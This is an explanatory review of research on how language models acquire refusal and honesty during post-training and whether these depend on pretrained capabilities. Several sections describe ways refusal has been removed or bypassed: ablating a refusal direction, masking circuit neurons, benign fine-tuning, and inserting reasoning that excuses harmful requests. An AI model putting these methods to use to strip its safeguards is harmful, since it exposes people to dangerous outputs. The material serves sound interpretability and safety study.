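# Whether safety behaviours learned late in training depend on earlier capabilities

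## How models are trained in stages, and what it means for safety to depend on capability

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. In the longest stage, the network learns grammar, facts, programming and much else from ordinary documents. Shorter stages afterwards turn it into an assistant, and this is usually when it learns to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly. The network can therefore already do a great deal before it learns these safety behaviours. How they depend on its earlier abilities matters to anyone who trains the model further, whether to remove the refusals or just to improve its maths.

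Refusal and honesty are different behaviours, and evidence about one may not apply to the other. Refusal means declining to do what a request asks, usually because it is harmful. Honesty means not stating falsehoods as fact, admitting uncertainty and not misleading the user. Developers test them separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has different sections for safe completions, hallucinations (made-up facts) and deceptive interactions with users. One behaviour can also change between models while the other stays about the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests about as well as the earlier Opus 4.8 but hallucinated slightly more, despite being more accurate overall.

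### From raw text to assistant

Most developers publish little about how they train their models. For its Olmo 3 models, however, the Allen Institute for AI released the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model for every stage of training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The network processes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other documents. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the network slightly so that it assigns a higher probability to the tokens that came next. Nobody marks any document as an example of good or bad behaviour.

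Midtraining comes next, and for Olmo 3 it uses 100 billion tokens. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an intermediate stage between large-scale pretraining and task-specific fine-tuning. The documents shift from general web text towards code, science and worked reasoning. The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the network's weights, falls from its plateau to nearly zero. *ReMiT* (2026) suggests that this can consolidate what the model has already learned. Olmo 3 then trains on another 50 to 100 billion tokens to practise working with long documents.

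The product is a base model, which responds to a question by continuing the text, whether or not the continuation answers it. Its training data can include assistant-style examples. Olmo 3's midtraining mix, for instance, deliberately includes instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the model for later training. So when a modern base model refuses a request, general web text is only one possible source of the refusal.

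Post-training is everything after that. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before it answers, goes through three steps:

1. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example responses, here to about 2.3 million prompts.
2. In preference training it gets pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse.
3. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Often the score comes from checking or running the output. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, code earns a reward only if it passes every test.

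Olmo 3 learns to refuse during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, from a small share of the data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, safety prompts make up about 4% of the fine-tuning prompts (about 90,000, compared with more than 950,000 in the maths category) and about 6% of the preference prompts. The model's overall safety score was 65.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 67.7 after preference training. It then rose to 70.7 during reinforcement learning, although the data for that stage have no safety category. Safety behaviour can evidently improve during a stage that does not target it.

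Honesty is not a separate category in these data. Some of it is probably covered by CoCoNot, a dataset in Olmo 3's safety category. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies only 2,596 of 6,526 CoCoNot prompts as raising safety concerns. The others include requests that are incomplete, indeterminate or beyond what a model can do. In these cases no harm is at stake, and a good reply admits a limit.

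Commercial developers follow the same broad order. Anthropic post-trained Opus 5 after pretraining, with the aim of matching its behaviour to the values in a document called Claude's constitution. But teaching safety late is a convention, and developers can start earlier. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular safety reflections to pretraining. On a jailbreak test of its base models, before any supervised fine-tuning, the paper reports an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model complies with) of 9.89% for an ordinary model and of 2.92% and 1.01% for two versions with reflections.

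### Looking inside a network

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model has billions of them, and they stay fixed once training ends.

Activations are the numbers that the network computes, using its weights, for one particular input. Every prompt produces different ones.

A model does that computation in successive steps called layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer takes the activations from the layer below, updates them and passes them to the layer above.

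A circuit is a small set of a network's components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *SafeEvo* (2026) extracted refusal circuits from base models. Each circuit had under 1% of the parameters and, running alone, refused 100% of a set of unfamiliar harmful queries. Behaviour on harmless queries matters just as much, because a circuit that refused everything would also score 100%.

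At a given layer, the activations for one token form a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. The usual way to find one is subtraction. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, took the average activations $h$ on 128 harmful requests and subtracted the average on 128 harmless ones:

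$$\mathbf{r} = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}(h) - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}(h)$$

This $\mathbf{r}$ is a refusal direction. The same subtraction with true and false statements gives a truthfulness direction.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It equals $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}/(\|\mathbf{u}\|\|\mathbf{v}\|)$, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

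A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of a model's activations into a probability, for instance that a statement is true. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Ablation means switching off a component or a direction to see what the model can no longer do. To ablate a direction $\mathbf{r}$, the experimenter subtracts from the activations $h$ the part that lies along it, leaving $h - \hat{\mathbf{r}}(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot h)$, where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1. When Du and colleagues did this to the post-trained version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 98% to 1%.

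Activation patching overwrites some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). Suppose a model labels "The city of Paris is in France" true and "The city of Seattle is in France" false. If copying one activation from the Paris run into the Seattle run changes the second answer to true, that activation helps to carry the fact. The method needs care because different metrics and ways of corrupting the input can lead to different interpretations (*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, 2023).

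Curvature describes how sharply the loss (the error that training reduces) rises as the weights move in a given direction. Once training has settled, a small change $\delta$ to the weights raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where the matrix $H$ holds the curvatures. Researchers often estimate $H$ with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much each weight change shifts the model's output probabilities. When the loss is measured on a particular skill, changes in high-curvature directions would damage that skill most.

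### Four meanings of "depends on"

The claim that safety depends on capability can mean at least four things.

1. *Reading.* The behaviour reads information that an earlier capability supplies. A model cannot refuse a request because of its content unless something in the network registers what the request is about.
2. *Inheritance.* The mechanism behind the behaviour already existed in the base model, and post-training strengthened or redirected it.
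3. *Sharing.* The behaviour uses weights that other skills use too, so training those skills disturbs it.
4. *Load-bearing.* Here the dependence runs the other way. Some capability that users want needs the safety behaviour, and anyone who removes the behaviour damages the capability.

To test whether a safety behaviour uses information the model represents, an experimenter can remove that information and see whether the behaviour changes. A probe alone would not show this. For example, the experimenter can run a harmful request and a closely matched harmless one, then replace the activations that seem to represent harmfulness in the harmful run with those from the harmless run. If the model stops refusing but still understands the request in other respects, the refusal used that information.

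Testing whether safety behaviours are inherited from the base model requires experiments on the base model itself. *SafeEvo* reports that base models refuse between 15% and 48% of harmful queries, and that ablating the refusal circuits found in them raises harmfulness substantially compared with random ablations of the same size. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses a gentler test that changes no weights. It puts a short opening phrase at the start of the Olmo 3 base model's reply and counts refusals on 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe requests. The phrase makes the model refuse more selectively, so the model must already have been able to tell the two kinds of prompt apart to some degree. Because that base model has been through midtraining, the experiment cannot show which of the earlier stages taught it to do so.

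Another approach is to take a direction from the base model and apply it to the post-trained model. Du and colleagues tried this for truthfulness and refusal. The truthfulness directions of the base and post-trained models were very similar, and probes built on the base model classified the post-trained model's activations about as well as probes built on that model itself. The refusal directions, however, had low cosine similarity. When the researchers ablated the base model's refusal direction in the post-trained Llama model, it still refused 95% of harmful requests.

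That result seems to count against inherited refusal and to conflict with the circuits in *SafeEvo*, but the conflict may be smaller than it seems. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, and ablating its own direction lowered that only to 17%, so the direction had little effect on refusal even in the base model. A mechanism could also survive post-training while the direction that carries its output changes. A model could use a direction that separates true statements from false ones to be honest, but it may have that direction and still assert something false.

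The basic test for shared weights is benign fine-tuning, which means training the model further on harmless data, such as maths problems, and measuring refusal before and after. Short runs often remove refusal, as a later section describes. A drop in refusal does not prove that the weights are shared, because maths training might have altered the activations that an unchanged refusal mechanism depends on. Repeating the run with the refusal mechanism's weights frozen would help distinguish these explanations. If refusal then persists, the damage came through those weights.

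To test the claim that capability depends on safety behaviours, researchers need to remove those behaviours and measure capability. Some developers already make something close to the right comparison model, a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training that planned and ran simulated covert influence operations more effectively than Claude Opus 5. This is only one skill, and a harmful one, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability in general depends on refusal.

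A model can satisfy some of these conditions and fail others. For example, post-training might build a new connection between a harm signal learned in pretraining and the model's refusals. That connection might use weights that maths also uses, even though no desired skill depends on the refusals. Findings about one model also should not be generalised to every model. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the popular idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing the underlying representations as a hypothesis specific to particular models and interventions.

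### A toy model of refusal

Let $h$ be the output of a harm detector, between 0 and 1, which the network learns early. Let $r$ be a refusal score, which it learns late:

$$r = a \cdot h - b$$

The model refuses when $r$ is above zero. Recognition, represented here by $h$, is detecting harm. Routing, represented by $a$ and $b$, is turning that detection into a refusal. Real refusal is more complicated, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* argues that a single direction does not capture it, but the arithmetic is enough to separate the four meanings.

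| State of the model | a | b | Harmful request | Harmless request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After post-training | 10 | 5 | h = 0.9, r = 4 | h = 0.1, r = −4 | Refuses only the harmful request |
| Later training lowers a | 4 | 5 | h = 0.9, r = −1.4 | h = 0.1, r = −4.6 | Answers both |
| Repair by lowering b | 4 | 2 | h = 0.9, r = 1.6 | h = 0.1, r = −1.6 | Refuses only the harmful request |
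| Detector damaged instead | 10 | 5 | h = 0.4, r = −1 | h = 0.4, r = −1 | Answers both |

Refusal depends on $h$ in both cases. When later training lowers $a$ to 4, the model answers the harmful request although the detector is intact, and either raising $a$ back to 10 or lowering $b$ to 2 restores refusal. The model also answers the harmful request when the detector is damaged, but no choice of $a$ and $b$ will fix this. Both requests now have the same $h$ and therefore the same $r$, so the model must refuse both or answer both. The model's answers alone would not distinguish these failures, but a probe for harmfulness would, since it would still separate the two requests in the first case and would fail to in the second.

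Inheritance depends on the values of $a$ and $b$ before post-training. If $a$ was 0 in the base model, nothing connected the detector to refusal, and post-training had to build the link. If $a$ was already 10 and $b$ was 9.5, the harmful request scored −0.5, just below the refusal threshold of 0, so the base model answered it. An opening cue that added 1 to every score would raise the harmful request to 0.5 and the harmless one to only −7.5, so the base model would refuse only the harmful request, without further training.

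Suppose a task that users want also depends on $a$, with output $y = a \cdot x$ for some input $x$. If the task works best at $a = 4$, training on it lowers $a$ from 10, which improves performance on the task but removes refusal as a side effect. Sharing the weight does nothing to protect safety in this case.

Suppose instead that the correct output is $10x$. With $a$ at 4, an input of 0.5 gives 2 instead of 5, so removing refusal by lowering $a$ now breaks the task as well. But raising $b$ to 10 gives the harmful request a score of −1, so the model answers it, and $y$ does not change because it does not depend on $b$. For refusal itself to be load-bearing, every easy way of switching it off would have to break the task, including ways that add new weights and leave the old ones alone. Attempts to engineer such a link, which a later section covers, have to meet that standard.

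## Refusal traced through training checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. Researchers can take the same measurement on a series of checkpoints to see when a mechanism appears and how later training changes it. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether post-training builds the refusal mechanism or strengthens one that the base model already has. Knowing how some better-understood circuits develop helps in judging the two papers.

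### How circuits form and change

The standard example is the induction head. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an induction head uses this to continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the head makes "B" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that these heads form abruptly, early in training, just as models get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Switching the heads off in small models removed much of the ability. The evidence for large models was weaker.

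A circuit that appears abruptly may still replace an earlier mechanism. In the small transformers studied in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), first-layer heads helped reduce the loss early in training. By the end, second-layer induction heads filled this role, and cutting the first-layer heads off from the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

Circuits also keep changing after they form. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in the Pythia family of models over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the 160-million-parameter model, one attention head started copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took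 over, and performance held steady. The algorithm also stayed the same at every checkpoint the researchers tested, with the same types of head passing the same types of information to one another.

Tigges and colleagues studied simple tasks and did not examine post-training, but their result is still a warning for research on refusal. They found that a mechanism can keep its function while its parts change, so finding different parts at two checkpoints does not prove that the mechanism is new.

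Later work tracks features, which are patterns that a model's activations represent, instead of heads. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains a crosscoder, which describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, a feature that detected the letters "ans" (as in "vans") had most of its effect at 1 and 4 billion tokens of training. A feature for words that refer to one woman had about a third of its effect at 286 billion tokens. Evidently, only some of what a model learns early stays in use.

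### Moral content and refusal in Olmo 3

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B to compare how refusal and moral content developed during training. For moral content, the study subtracted the average activations on neutral text from the average on morally loaded text, separately for datasets of moral stories, fables and everyday ethical statements. The three resulting directions span what the paper calls the moral subspace.

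This subspace forms early. After 1,000 training steps, its cosine similarity to its final pretrained form was already 0.869, and by the end of pretraining it was 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, which lowered the cosine to 0.757. Preference training and reinforcement learning did not rotate it further. A linear probe identified moral content with 100% accuracy at all 25 checkpoints.

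The refusal direction has a different history. Reblitz-Richardson found a precursor in the base model by the usual subtraction and compared it with the refusal direction of the post-trained model. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, far below 0.5, the study's threshold for saying that one had developed into the other. The similarity was still higher than chance, since random directions with the same spread as the model's activations exceeded 0.070 only 5% of the time. Noise does not explain the low figure, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly.

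The precursor also did not move towards the final refusal direction as pretraining went on. Over 13 late checkpoints, its similarity to its own final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, but its similarity to the final refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training built most of the refusal direction.

The contrast between 0.999 and 0.155 exaggerates the difference, though. The 0.999 compares pretraining checkpoints with one another, and the precursor is just as stable by that measure. The 0.155 compares the base model with the post-trained one. The matching figure for moral content is 0.757, which is still much higher than 0.155.

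Position in the text may also matter. The study averaged moral content over the words of a passage but measured refusal at the formatting token just before the assistant's reply. Little in a base model's training would have given that token a particular role, so some of the change may come from learning the chat format. The 13 checkpoints also begin when the precursor is already close to its final form, so they provide little evidence about earlier pretraining.

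A smaller model in the same family gives similar results with a different test. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, computed a refusal direction at each released stage of Olmo 2 1B and ablated it. The base model refused very little, and ablation made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of the 60 harmful prompts, and ablating the direction stopped some of those refusals. The direction stayed nearly the same in later stages, but ablating it then removed much more refusal.

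Labunets also proposes a reason why post-training would create a single direction. Suppose training teaches the model to start its reply with the token $r$. At the last layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations $h$ is

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = W(p - e_r) = Wp - w_r$$

where $p$ is the model's predicted probabilities for the next token, $e_r$ is a vector with a 1 for token $r$ and 0 elsewhere, the columns of $W$ are the output vectors of all the tokens, and $w_r$ is the one for $r$. Training moves activations against the gradient, and therefore towards $w_r$. If most refusals in the data start with "I'm sorry", then most harmful prompts get a push in the same direction, whatever the request was about.

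To test this, Labunets simulated training steps on the finished model. Steps towards refusals moved the middle-layer activations along the refusal direction, and steps towards other text moved them the opposite way. Labunets also fine-tuned the model to refuse chemistry questions using between 1 and 16 different opening words. When the opening words were more varied, ablating a single direction removed less of the refusal behaviour. These results show that refusal training can produce such a direction, but neither experiment reproduced the model's original training.

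Refusal directions can survive later training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to use several directions for refusal, which it identifies at different stages of training. In the final version of Llama-3-8B, eight of these directions were still more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Adding any one of five of them to the activations on harmless prompts lowered the model's compliance to below 80%.

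### What the refusal decision uses

A newly built refusal mechanism still needs information about the request, and Reblitz-Richardson used activation patching to find out what information it takes from the rest of the network. The experiment paired similar requests, such as one for help with embezzling from an employer and one for help with handling the employer's money honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from the model's run on one request into its run on the other, then measured how far this moved the model, just before its reply, along the refusal direction and along a judgment direction that separates approving from disapproving moral verdicts.

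The next step was to copy only the part of the difference within the 1, 3, 8 or 16 leading directions of moral content. If refusal drew on moral content broadly, the effect on refusal should keep growing as more directions were copied.

| Moral directions copied | Share of full effect on judgment | Share of full effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
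| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The effect on judgment kept growing, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Copying a single harm direction, computed from harmful and harmless requests, gave 0.33. Reblitz-Richardson infers that refusal in Olmo 3 depends on a signal that the request is harmful rather than on the model's broader moral knowledge.

The evidence supports the negative half of that conclusion better than the positive half. If the harm direction accounts for about a third of the effect, most of what moves refusal in this experiment remains unidentified. The sample was also small. With 42 pairs, the 95% interval for the difference between judgment and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. By the study's estimate, settling the question would take about 140 pairs. The experiment also measured movement along internal directions, not actual refusals. Olmo 3 refused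 only about 17% of the worst requests in a series of graded severity, so there were few refusals to study.

Ablation gives more direct evidence that refusal and moral judgment are separate. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the weights, Olmo 3's refusal rate on a set of borderline and harmful requests fell from 25% to zero. Its accuracy on moral judgments barely changed (0.73 against 0.75), and probes for moral content still worked perfectly.

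The effect of removing the refusal direction depends heavily on the method. In a separate test on 100 harmful requests, Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the direction from the activations at one layer, without changing the weights, and refusal rose from 62% to 78%. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17, all in coherent text, while subtracting random directions changed none of its decisions. The direction clearly affects refusal, but subtracting it does not simply turn refusal off.

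### Exceptions in other models

Reblitz-Richardson ran related tests on three other post-trained models, and the results differed.

In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal did draw on broad moral content. Copying the moral directions at layer 12 reproduced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while copying the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59. Some of this contrast with Olmo 3 depends on the choice of layer. At layer 12, Olmo 3's figures were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, so the gap between them was much narrower than in the table above.

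Trying to remove refusal from Llama also lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60, whereas removing random directions left accuracy at about 0.75. Refusal itself fell only from 90% to 47.5%. When Reblitz-Richardson applied the edit at half strength, accuracy had already dropped but refusal had not changed. So a capability can be entangled with refusal in one model and separate from it in another. Refusal may have fallen only partway because the edit changed just one layer. Du and colleagues reduced refusal in the same model to 1% by subtracting a direction from its activations.

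Qwen2.5-7B gave an intermediate result. The moral directions had more effect on its refusals than the harm direction alone (0.54 against 0.38), but 19 pairs were too few to tell whether refusal depended on moral content as much as moral judgment did. Ablation removed all of its refusals but left its moral judgment within the range that random ablations produced.

GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, was the hardest to change by ablation. Ablating a single direction never removed its refusals without making the text incoherent, and the best coherent attempt flipped only 4% of them. Inserting reasoning worked much better. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in 7 of 7 cases. When the inserted reasoning excused a harmful request, the model complied in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 in a repeat of the experiment.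 The model's refusal direction resembles its harm direction, but the study did not run the patching test on this model.

Only Olmo 3 came with checkpoints, so these tests cannot show whether post-training built refusal in the other three.

### Searching for refusal circuits in base models

Base models refuse some harmful requests, and *SafeEvo* looks for the neurons responsible. It searches the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, and treats each output of their weight matrices as a neuron. Every neuron gets a mask of 1 (keep) or 0 (switch off). Training changes only the masks.

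The search divides the neurons into a circuit $C$ and everything else, $\bar{C}$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(C) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{comply}}(\bar{C}) + 0.05\,S(C)$$

The first term is low when the model refuses harmful requests using only the neurons in $C$. The second is low when the model gives harmful answers without those neurons. $S(C)$ penalises large circuits by adding up the average mask values across the weight matrices. Attention heads stay switched on throughout. For the ablation experiments, the search used 100 harmful prompts and stopped after 50 updates.

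This objective does not reward circuits for answering harmless requests, so the isolated circuits' perfect refusal rate is weak evidence that they can recognise harm.

The ablation results are more informative because ablation leaves the rest of the model intact. This table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | Intact | Circuit ablated | Random neurons ablated |
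|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 91% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42% | 88% | 35% |

The paper's appendix shows that the Mistral model in this test was the instruction-tuned version, although the paper describes all three models as base models. So the evidence about base models comes from Llama and Qwen.

*SafeEvo* next trained the Llama base model to refuse and searched for a circuit at each of 20 checkpoints, starting every search from the previous circuit. The overlap between neighbouring circuits (the neurons in both as a percentage of the neurons in either) fell from 98% at the start to 78%. The base model's circuit overlapped by about 60% with those from later checkpoints. However, independent searches on a single checkpoint produced circuits that overlapped by only 26%.

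That last figure makes the others hard to interpret. If the same model contains several sets of neurons that pass the test, a change from one checkpoint to the next may come from the search as well as from the model. Continuity may also come from the search, since each search started from the previous result. Still, a 26% overlap is far more than the roughly 0.5% expected from two random selections of this size. Some of the same neurons were found repeatedly, and *SafeEvo* suggests they may have to do with basic language ability.

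### Confining safety training to one circuit

*SafeEvo* then asks whether these neurons are a good place to train refusal. Ordinary safety training can make a model worse at other tasks, and the paper suggests that this happens because changes to refusal circuits spill over into weights that other skills need. Its method, Safety Circuit Alignment, allows changes only to the circuit found before safety training:

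$$W' = W + MBA$$

Here $W$ is an original weight matrix, $BA$ is the product of two small trainable matrices (as in LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with fewer resources), and $M$ sets every row outside the circuit to zero. The researchers compared this method with ordinary LoRA and with the same method applied to an equal number of random neurons.

For Llama after supervised fine-tuning, the results were:

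| Training | Attack success on HarmBench | Score on maths problems | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 50.3% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 17.0% | 45.8% | 18.8% |
| Random neurons | 18.9% | 49.1% | 2.8% |
| Refusal circuit | 5.7% | 48.9% | 1.6% |

Training random neurons preserved maths ability slightly better than training the circuit and avoided most of the unnecessary refusals. Those benefits seem to come mainly from changing few weights, regardless of which ones, so they give little support to the spillover explanation. Training the circuit did produce stronger refusal. Over four training runs per model, average attack success was 5.5% for the circuit and 20.3% for random neurons in Llama, 11.3% and 19.8% in Qwen, and 5.4% and 12.6% in Mistral.

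Training the circuit does not always work better than ordinary training. In Qwen, ordinary supervised fine-tuning reduced attack success to 0.6%, compared with 6.9% for training the circuit in the same test. Llama's low rate of unnecessary refusals came with weaker protection against harmful prompts worded to resemble harmless ones. On these prompts, training the circuit lowered attack success only from 64.5% to 62%, while ordinary LoRA lowered it to 50.5%.

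### Newly built or inherited?

Reblitz-Richardson finds that post-training builds refusal, while *SafeEvo* finds that refusal circuits already exist before post-training. Both can be true because they measure different things. Reblitz-Richardson compares directions in the activations and *SafeEvo* looks for neurons, and a mechanism can remain after the direction that carries its output is gone.

The base models also differ in how often they refuse. On HarmBench, the intact base versions of Llama and Qwen in *SafeEvo* refused 55% and 61% of requests, whereas the base model that Labunets tested refused very little. Fine-tuned models may inherit more refusal from some base models than from others, perhaps because those base models' pretraining data included more conversations with AI assistants.

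A more serious problem is that learning a mask can create a function as well as find one. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) took an image network with random weights and searched for a subset of connections that could classify pictures. The best subset matched the performance of a trained network of moderate size (ResNet-34), though no weight had changed. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) did the same for translation. With word embeddings from a trained model, a subset of a random one-layer transformer reached 98% of the score of a small trained transformer. Neither random network could do its task before the search, so the skill came from choosing which connections to switch off. A trained language model contains much more useful structure for a mask to select from.

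*SafeEvo* includes a random-ablation control, which shows that removing an arbitrary 1% or so of neurons usually has less effect than removing the chosen ones. Because only the chosen set was selected through training, the control does not rule out that the effect comes partly from the selection process. The training objective directly rewarded harmful answers once the circuit was removed, so the rise in attack success to about 90% is partly the result the search was optimising for. In effect, the search fine-tuned the model to comply by masking neurons instead of changing weights.

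The control is also weak. It used only one random selection per model, and in Qwen the random ablation raised attack success by 31 percentage points, more than half of the 56-point rise from ablating the circuit.

*Break It Down* (2023), a study of how networks divide tasks into parts, describes a better control, which is to repeat the same mask training on models with random weights. If that succeeds, the masks provide little evidence about what the original model had learned. For refusal, researchers could add a language model whose pretraining data contained no refusals. If the search found equally good refusal circuits in that model, finding them in Llama would not be evidence of inheritance.

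Some of *SafeEvo*'s evidence survives this objection. Base models refuse some requests, so something in them must produce those refusals. The search was short, its results carried over to unfamiliar prompts, and training the chosen neurons worked better than training random ones. The neurons clearly have some influence on refusal. They may already have been part of a refusal mechanism, or they may just strongly influence how a reply begins, which would make them a convenient place to teach a model to open with "I'm sorry".

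For Olmo 3, the evidence favours a mostly new mechanism that uses older information. In terms of the toy model, the base model already has a harm signal $h$, but the weight $a$ that connects it to refusal is small, and post-training builds most of that connection. For Llama and Qwen, inheritance is more plausible but unproven. A direct test would be to find a circuit in a base model and then ablate the same neurons after post-training. *SafeEvo* instead ran a new search at each checkpoint, so it does not show whether the original neurons still mattered.

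### What the pretraining run leaves behind

Even a completely new refusal mechanism depends on the base model it is added to. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence. They took 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order. They then tested all 150 resulting models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past refusal, and sampled 20 responses per prompt from each model.

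Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 between their failure rates after correcting for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data and 0.779 for models pretrained on different data, so which prompts a model failed on depended much more on the individual run than on the dataset. The dataset had more influence on how often a model failed, accounting for about half of the variation.

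The random seed, which sets a run's starting weights and the order of its data, does not explain this. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, and the correlation was still only 0.844. Tiny differences in the processors' arithmetic were apparently enough to make the runs diverge. Replacing the safety data with examples from other public datasets barely changed the gap between same-run and different-run pairs.

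The study's automatic judge counted many refusals as compliance. Correcting for this lowered the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. The judge's errors do not seem to explain the main result, because hand-labelled responses from four of the models showed the same pattern. Whether this pattern holds for much larger models is unknown.

This experiment leaves open whether refusal is inherited, because different runs could produce either different refusal circuits or different representations of harm for a new mechanism to use. It is evidence against the idea that safety training adds a self-contained module that works the same way on any base model. The results also matter to developers who repeat a pretraining run. The attack template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of comparisons when only the safety training was repeated, but in 27% after a new pretraining run on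 the same data.

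## What finished models compute when they refuse

Few developers publish training checkpoints, so most research on refusal uses finished chat models. Researchers change something inside a model while it processes a request and see whether it still refuses. This can show which parts of the network contribute to a refusal and in what order they act, but not when they formed during training, because a mechanism in an early layer may have appeared late in training.

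### One direction that controls refusal

The best-known result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed refusal directions by the usual subtraction and chose the one that controlled refusal best. Removing that direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Removal barely changed scores on capability tests, so the skills in those tests did not depend on refusal.

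A direction can control a behaviour without being the whole mechanism behind it. In the toy model of refusal, pushing the score $r$ below zero stops every refusal but leaves the harm detector $h$ and the weights $a$ and $b$ unchanged. Arditi and colleagues cautioned that the meaning of their direction was unclear.

One direction may have so much control over refusal because the activations that carry the decision use few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that activations just before the reply use about 9 to 15 independent dimensions in four chat models. The estimate for activations within the prompt text was more than 30 in the three models with figures for both positions.

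Later work found more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed one for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety and content-policy refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for unclear requests or missing abilities. Yet adding any of them to a model's activations (steering) gave the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all refusals share a core of features, while other features shape the style of each kind. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly concludes that a shared commitment to refuse comes first and then takes a form specific to the type of refusal. The 2024 direction now looks like one of several effective ways to control refusal.

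### Early evidence from base models

Some base models refuse harmful requests, although researchers in 2024 commonly assumed that models learned to refuse only in post-training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and their chat versions, and counted replies that opened with phrases such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the instructions on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

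Kissane and colleagues then steered the base models with refusal directions taken from either the base models or their chat versions. Both kinds raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%. In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, ablating the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. The researchers concluded that chat training had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

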